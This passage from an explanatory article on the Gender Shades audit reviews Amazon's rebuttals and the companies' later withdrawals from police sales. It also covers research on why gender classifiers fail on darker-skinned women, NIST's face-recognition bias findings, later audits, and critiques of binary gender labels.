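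Wood objected that the auditors had not disclosed the confidence threshold they used, and noted that Amazon recommended 99% for police work. That recommendation was for matching identities, the task Wood said the audit had not tested. But ITIF pointed out that Amazon's documentation also recommended a 99% threshold for classification where mistakes could harm someone. The auditors had applied no threshold. Buolamwini answered that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that many users keep the default settings.

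Biometric Update reported that a spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, a Rekognition customer, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later said it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon's own advice on thresholds had been inconsistent. In 2018, after the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Rekognition had wrongly matched members of Congress with people in a criminal database, an Amazon spokesperson recommended a threshold of at least 95%. A company blog post the same day put the minimum at 99%, according to *About Face*, published by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

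Wood also said that the auditors had used an outdated version of Rekognition, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. The version was outdated when the results came out in January 2019, but not when the auditors tested it. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version. Biometric Update mentioned a retest "after a couple of months" that found no improvement, but it gave no date, so the retest may have come before the November update. The result of 99.75% in October 2019 shows that Amazon's gender classifier had improved greatly by then.

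Amazon cited two tests it had run. In the first, it ran gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Buolamwini objected that nobody could assess the claim without details of the images. Amazon also did not publish the error rates, and it grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin type.

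In its other test, which used facial recognition, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. This is reassuring about false matches, but a strict threshold can prevent them by also rejecting genuine matches, as Zhou and colleagues had found with their own system. Amazon did not say how many genuine matches Rekognition had missed.

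Amazon had a better case on access to data. Wood said that his team could not reproduce the audit's results and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate. In February 2019 Michael Punke, Amazon's head of global public policy, wrote in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that outside testers had refused to release their data and test settings. The auditors had not released PPB. This made it harder for companies to tune their systems to the benchmark, but it also prevented a company facing a damaging result from checking that result on the same images. Punke also supported national legislation, human review of police matches and the 99% threshold.

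### Diversity in Faces and the question of consent

If unbalanced data had caused the errors, more varied data was an obvious remedy. In January 2019, days after the repeat audit became public, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for one million photographs. VentureBeat reported that IBM took the photographs from a public collection with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, and described each face using ten coding schemes from the scientific literature, covering age, gender and measurements such as nose length and forehead height. IBM offered the data to researchers on request, to help them study how well face software worked on different kinds of faces.

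NBC News revealed in March 2019 that IBM had used the photographs, which came from Flickr, without asking the photographers or the people in them. *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM’s facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020) describes the controversy that followed. A photographer's licence to reuse a picture does not show that the person pictured agreed to have their face measured for research on face recognition.

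Raji and colleagues saw this as a risk of auditing itself and warned that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. Buolamwini had tried to limit the problem in her own benchmark. In May 2019 she told a committee of the US House of Representatives that she had deliberately chosen politicians' portraits, and that both researchers and companies needed guidelines on whose faces to collect (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). Official portraits are a better source than private people's holiday pictures, although the politicians had not volunteered for the test either.

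She also testified that software that identifies skin type or gender accurately can help the police profile people, a problem that better data would not solve. She cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a video search by skin tone, and she asked Congress to halt police use of face technology until regulations were in place.

### Withdrawals and pauses

IBM began to withdraw from face recognition before the protests of 2020. In September 2019 it removed the face-detection tool from its public API, and Rivero reported that it wound down the service for existing clients over the following months. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told US senators that the company was leaving face recognition. IBM stopped research and development as well as sales, but kept software that recognises objects, such as crops.

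Amazon and Microsoft took narrower steps the same month. Amazon paused police use of its face-recognition products for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its own until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

The protests over the killing of George Floyd explain the timing of these announcements much better than the audit does. Amazon had spent the previous year defending its sales to the police against the audit and its supporters, and it changed course within weeks of the protests. Krishna's letter objected to mass surveillance and racial profiling, which are possible even with an accurate system.

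The audit's contribution came earlier and is harder to measure. Amazon shareholders cited it in an ACLU letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Maria De-Arteaga, a researcher on AI ethics, told Rivero that work by Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji "started this conversation". IBM removed its public tool in 2019, before the protests, but it did so six months after the revelations about Flickr, so the dispute over consent is at least as likely a cause as the error rates.

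In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire gender, age and emotion labels from its face service. IBM had already left the market, so two of the three companies in the original audit had given up gender classification.

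## Later research on causes and on other systems

The audit did not explain why the software failed so often on darker-skinned women. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research tested the most obvious possible cause, skin colour, by changing it in the photographs.

### Skin colour and hair

PPB's terms of use barred the IBM team from using the original portraits, so they collected 1,204 others from the same six parliaments. They ran these through IBM's updated product as it stood in August 2018. It correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and about 99% of everyone else, close to the repeat audit's results.

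The team then separated the brightness of each portrait from its hue, because brightness accounted for nearly all the variation in skin type. They used two methods to lighten the skin in the portraits of darker-skinned women. The first raised the brightness of all skin pixels by the same amount. The second, which was slower but more realistic, adjusted the whole range of brightness values to match that of a lighter face. IBM's software correctly classified five more of the 212 darker-skinned women after the first method and nine more after the second. When the team darkened the skin of the 296 lighter-skinned women, the first method caused no new errors and the second caused two.

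Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair when the effect is measured across all 212 women, but the software had misclassified only about 37 of them (an accuracy of 82.5%), so lightening corrected between a seventh and a quarter of the mistakes. The version that Gender Shades tested in 2017 may also have depended more on skin tone than the updated one. Lightening a finished photograph also cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record in a dark face, and the audit had raised this failure as one possible explanation.

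The team noticed that most of the misclassified women had short hair, and sorted all the women by hair length:

| Women in IBM's test | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

Hair length explains only part of the gap. If the darker-skinned women had had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter-skinned women, accuracy for the darker-skinned women would have risen from about 80% to 84%, closing less than a third of the gap with lighter-skinned women, for whom accuracy was 95%. This estimate is rough because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper counts 33 misclassified darker-skinned women, 29 of them with short hair, but the percentages in its table imply about 43.

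The researchers cropped the portraits to the face to remove all hair. IBM's product could not process such tight crops, so they trained substitute classifiers on photographs of celebrities. One, built on facial features extracted by IBM's software, correctly classified 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. Another, built on a newer network, correctly classified between 75% and 82% of darker-skinned women and at least 95% of lighter-skinned women. Something in the face must therefore contribute to the gap in these classifiers. The experiment does not rule out an effect of hair on IBM's product, which processed images that included it.

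Muthukumar and colleagues suspected that lips, eyes and cheeks contributed to the errors, partly because of make-up. Those features stood out when they used a method that finds the smallest part of a picture sufficient for a "female" label. This is weaker evidence than the lightening test because it came from yet another classifier and shows what was enough for a correct answer, which may differ from what caused the wrong ones.

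In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) varied hair length as well as skin tone. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, which had an interest in the results. They used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, combining two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders in each set and keeping everything else as similar as the generator allowed. Because the people did not exist, the researchers based the correct labels on ratings from online workers, with five workers rating each attribute of each face. After discarding children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, they had 5,335 images.

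The researchers trained two classifiers of the same design, one on the celebrity collection CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection assembled to balance racial groups. They did not test any commercial products. On the team's own copy of PPB, both classifiers did significantly worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the matched artificial faces, skin tone made no consistent difference. In a regression that estimated each attribute's separate effect, gender, hair length, age, make-up and facial hair all affected the error rate, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Short hair led to more mistakes on women but hardly affected results for men.

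The generator sometimes changed more than one feature at once. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, and turning a darker-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could have made darker-skinned women easier to classify and so hidden a real difference. The generator's training images also over-represented White faces. Darkening such a face may not make it resemble a Senegalese politician's, so the experiment is better evidence about skin colour than about face shape.

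The two studies agree on skin colour but not on hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues argued that hair length and skin colour go together in PPB, so a bias based on hair length looks like a bias against darker-skinned women. They recommended training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. Hair length is probably not the full explanation, because in IBM's figures its software did worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women with hair of similar length. The teams also seem to have defined "short" differently, since Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote that almost no lighter-skinned women in PPB had short hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46%. Hair probably affects classification when it is visible in the image, but other features still produce a gap in accuracy without it.

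Research on the causes does not change the error rates that the audit measured. If software mislabels short-haired women, and darker-skinned women in some population more often have short hair, it will mislabel more of them even if skin colour is not itself the cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy and for judging how far the result generalises. Hairstyles and make-up differ between countries and professions, so the gap could be larger or smaller among women who are not African politicians.

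### How much balanced training data helps

IBM and Microsoft responded to the audit by using more varied training data, but later experiments suggest that this has a limited effect. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) trained five networks on FairFace, where Black people made up 14% of the training images, about the same share as most of the other six groups. Most of the networks reached about 91% accuracy overall, but all five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%. The researchers suggested that differences in facial bone structure might be the reason.

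Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, kept the network the same and changed only the training data. They compared two existing collections with a new one, BalancedFace, which they built to even out combinations of age, race and gender. The percentages of correct labels were:

| Training data | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
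|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 55.0 | 92.5 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| FairFace | 65.0 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 74.7 |
| BalancedFace | 72.1 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 76.0 |

Accuracy on Black women rose by 17 points between the first row and the last, but accuracy on Black men fell by 19. The average of the two fell from 73.8% to 72.8%. The balanced data seems mainly to have made the network more likely to label a Black face "female", which spread the mistakes more evenly without reducing them. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers split each collection into its own training and test images, so the three models were probably tested on different faces.

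### Face recognition and the NIST study

Like Amazon, some researchers objected that people cited Gender Shades as evidence about face recognition, although it tested gender classification. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, pointed to the New York Times headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) likewise says that media coverage generally fails to separate the two tasks.

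NIST made the same complaint in its own study of demographic differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST wrote that two widely cited studies of gender classification on Black women "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had used the results to condemn such algorithms. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, quotes the passage in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. NIST also credited the studies with serving as a "cautionary tale" about uneven results, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

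The objection is correct, but NIST also found large differences in face recognition. Its study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates often varied by a factor of less than 3.

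NIST reported that in one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for White faces. The pattern depended on the algorithm. According to infoDOCKET, many, but not all, algorithms produced more false matches for African American women when searching a collection. Some algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces. This fits the earlier finding about Western and Asian systems that led Buolamwini and Gebru to include Face++ in their audit.

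Campaigners and the technology's defenders drew opposite conclusions. Privacy SOS, a campaign site, stressed that most of the algorithms gave 10 to 100 times more false matches for Black women than for White men. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* focused on the most accurate algorithms, several of which falsely matched Black or Asian women at a rate of 0.003% or less, compared with 0.001% for White men. ITIF had a point, since buyers can choose one of these algorithms. But its claim that seven of the top algorithms showed no bias in false matches covered only White, Black and Asian men and White women, leaving out Black and Asian women.

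Even a very low false-match rate can produce many errors in a large search. At a rate of 0.003%, comparing one face with a million others from the same group would produce about 30 false matches, compared with 10 at 0.001%. Patrick Grother of NIST told reporters that a missed match in a one-to-one check might be just an inconvenience, which a second attempt can fix. A false match in a search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

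Buolamwini called the NIST study a "comprehensive rebuttal" to researchers and vendors who had said that bias was not an issue or had been overcome. The study does answer their claims, because NIST tested recognition directly.

Qiu and colleagues looked for a connection between gender-classification errors and face-recognition errors in about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs. When gender software had mislabelled one of two different people, recognition software was less likely to confuse them than when both labels were right. A plausible reason is that one of them looked male to the software and the other female. However, people whose photographs had a mix of right and wrong gender labels were harder to match from one photograph to another. So a misgendered photograph usually carries a lower risk of a false match, the type of error for which NIST found the biggest differences between groups.

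### Later audits of gender classification

Qiu and colleagues also provided some evidence on whether the 2018 improvements extended beyond PPB. On PPB itself, Microsoft's software classified 95.9% of darker-skinned women correctly and Amazon's 96.7%, but the researchers warned that the companies might in effect have trained on PPB by then. On the mugshots, which have no connection with PPB, Microsoft's software classified 96.3% of African American women and 99.8% of White men correctly, compared with 92.9% and 99.5% for Amazon's. Both companies' improvements therefore seem to have carried over to other photographs, although African American women still had the highest error rate.

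*Saving Face*, by Raji and colleagues, compared gender classification with other tasks in the test on which Amazon scored 99.75%. The test used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and skin group. For Microsoft and Amazon, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was at most half a percentage point on gender. On age, where a guess within eight years counted as correct, the gap was more than 29 points, and darker-skinned women were again the worst-served group.

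The study had no earlier age scores for comparison, so it cannot show how much the age estimates had changed since the first audit. The lighter-skinned women also averaged 32 years old and the darker-skinned women 37, and this difference could directly affect the result.

Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, tested three commercial services and two free programs on faces from regions that PPB left out. They used photographs of 6,579 cricketers, 931 of them women, downloaded from a sports website. They classed Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa as the Global North, and Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies as the Global South. One of the free programs is called DeepFace but is not Facebook's 2014 system.

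| Women classified correctly (%) | Global North (562) | Global South (369) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.26 | 88.35 |
| Amazon | 95.37 | 82.11 |
| Face++ | 89.68 | 61.25 |
| DeepFace (free program) | 75.98 | 26.29 |
| Libfaceid (free program) | 30.25 | 15.18 |

All five programs correctly classified at least 97% of the men in both regions. Face++ mislabelled more than a third of the women from the Global South but still scored about 96.6% overall, because men made up 86% of the photographs.

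The Face++ result is surprising because its error rate for darker-skinned women on PPB had fallen to 4.1% by August 2018. That improvement may not have extended to South Asian and Caribbean women. The test does not isolate one cause, since the cricketers also differ from politicians in dress and hairstyle, and Jaiswal and colleagues compared regions without labelling skin type. But they found a similar weakness in a separate collection of Indian volunteers, where the gap between men and women was 19 points for Face++, under 4 points for Amazon and zero for Microsoft.

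Jaiswal and colleagues then adjusted the free DeepFace program with 16 photographs, one woman and one man from each team. On a small test set, its accuracy on women from the Global South rose from 30% to about 89%, while its accuracy on men from the same countries fell from 100% to 91%. Sixteen photographs are too few to teach a program much about what women around the world look like, so much of the change probably came from a general shift toward answering "female", as with BalancedFace. Here, though, the gain for women was far larger than the loss for men.

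Some free software also shows the gap on artificial faces. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) made 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and tested three free gender classifiers on them. On faces that the newer version made from a description of only race and gender, InsightFace and DeepFace each classified 58.5% of Black women correctly, their lowest score for any group of women. The third classifier, trained on FairFace, was correct for at least 95.5% of women in every racial group with either version.

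Adding an adjective to the request made a large difference. InsightFace recognised just 1% of the "unhappy" Black women from the newer generator as women. Even the FairFace classifier's accuracy fell to about 89% for women on some negative descriptions. Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the gender in the request, so if the generator drew a man when asked for a woman, a classifier that labelled the image correctly would be marked wrong. The FairFace classifier's high scores suggest that such mistakes were rare for requests without an adjective. Krishnan and colleagues' networks, trained on the same collection, averaged only 74.9% on Black women, but they were tested on varied photographs from Flickr, which are probably much harder to classify than generated front views.

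### Objections to the task itself

All these tests treat "female" and "male" as the only possible answers. A 2019 study by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues sorted photographs by hashtags such as #transwoman and #transman and submitted them to commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) reproduces the results. On average, the services labelled 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men correctly, but only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. Amazon's score for trans men was 61.7%. No service could classify non-binary people correctly, because none had a label for them.

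Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that such failures follow from the task itself. On their account, gender depends on how people identify themselves, but software that has only an image of a face must rely on physical features and style. This makes mistakes likely for anyone whose appearance departs from social expectations, including women with short hair and no make-up. The experiments on hair and make-up lend some support to this argument. Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the label, as they would correct a person who misgendered them. That could work in an app that shows users how it has classified them, but not for people classified by a camera without their knowledge.

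Raji and colleagues object on different grounds. They point out that even a correct label can do harm, for example by promoting gender stereotypes, and that work on closing the accuracy gap may make a harmful task seem normal. In their view, an audit can justify delaying or stopping a product, but a good score alone does not justify using one.

Companies were already selling gender classification, and the case for measuring and fixing it starts there. Jaiswal and colleagues list marketing, personalised recommendations and surveillance among its uses, and note that people in the Global South may have fewer legal remedies when it goes wrong. If an operator uses gender labels to narrow a search, a wrong label can exclude the person sought, and testing by group shows whom this affects most. People who want the products withdrawn need error rates as much as people who want them improved. But better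 training data can help only people who fit one of the two labels. Both labels are wrong for a non-binary person, so a vendor would have to change the labels or stop assigning them.
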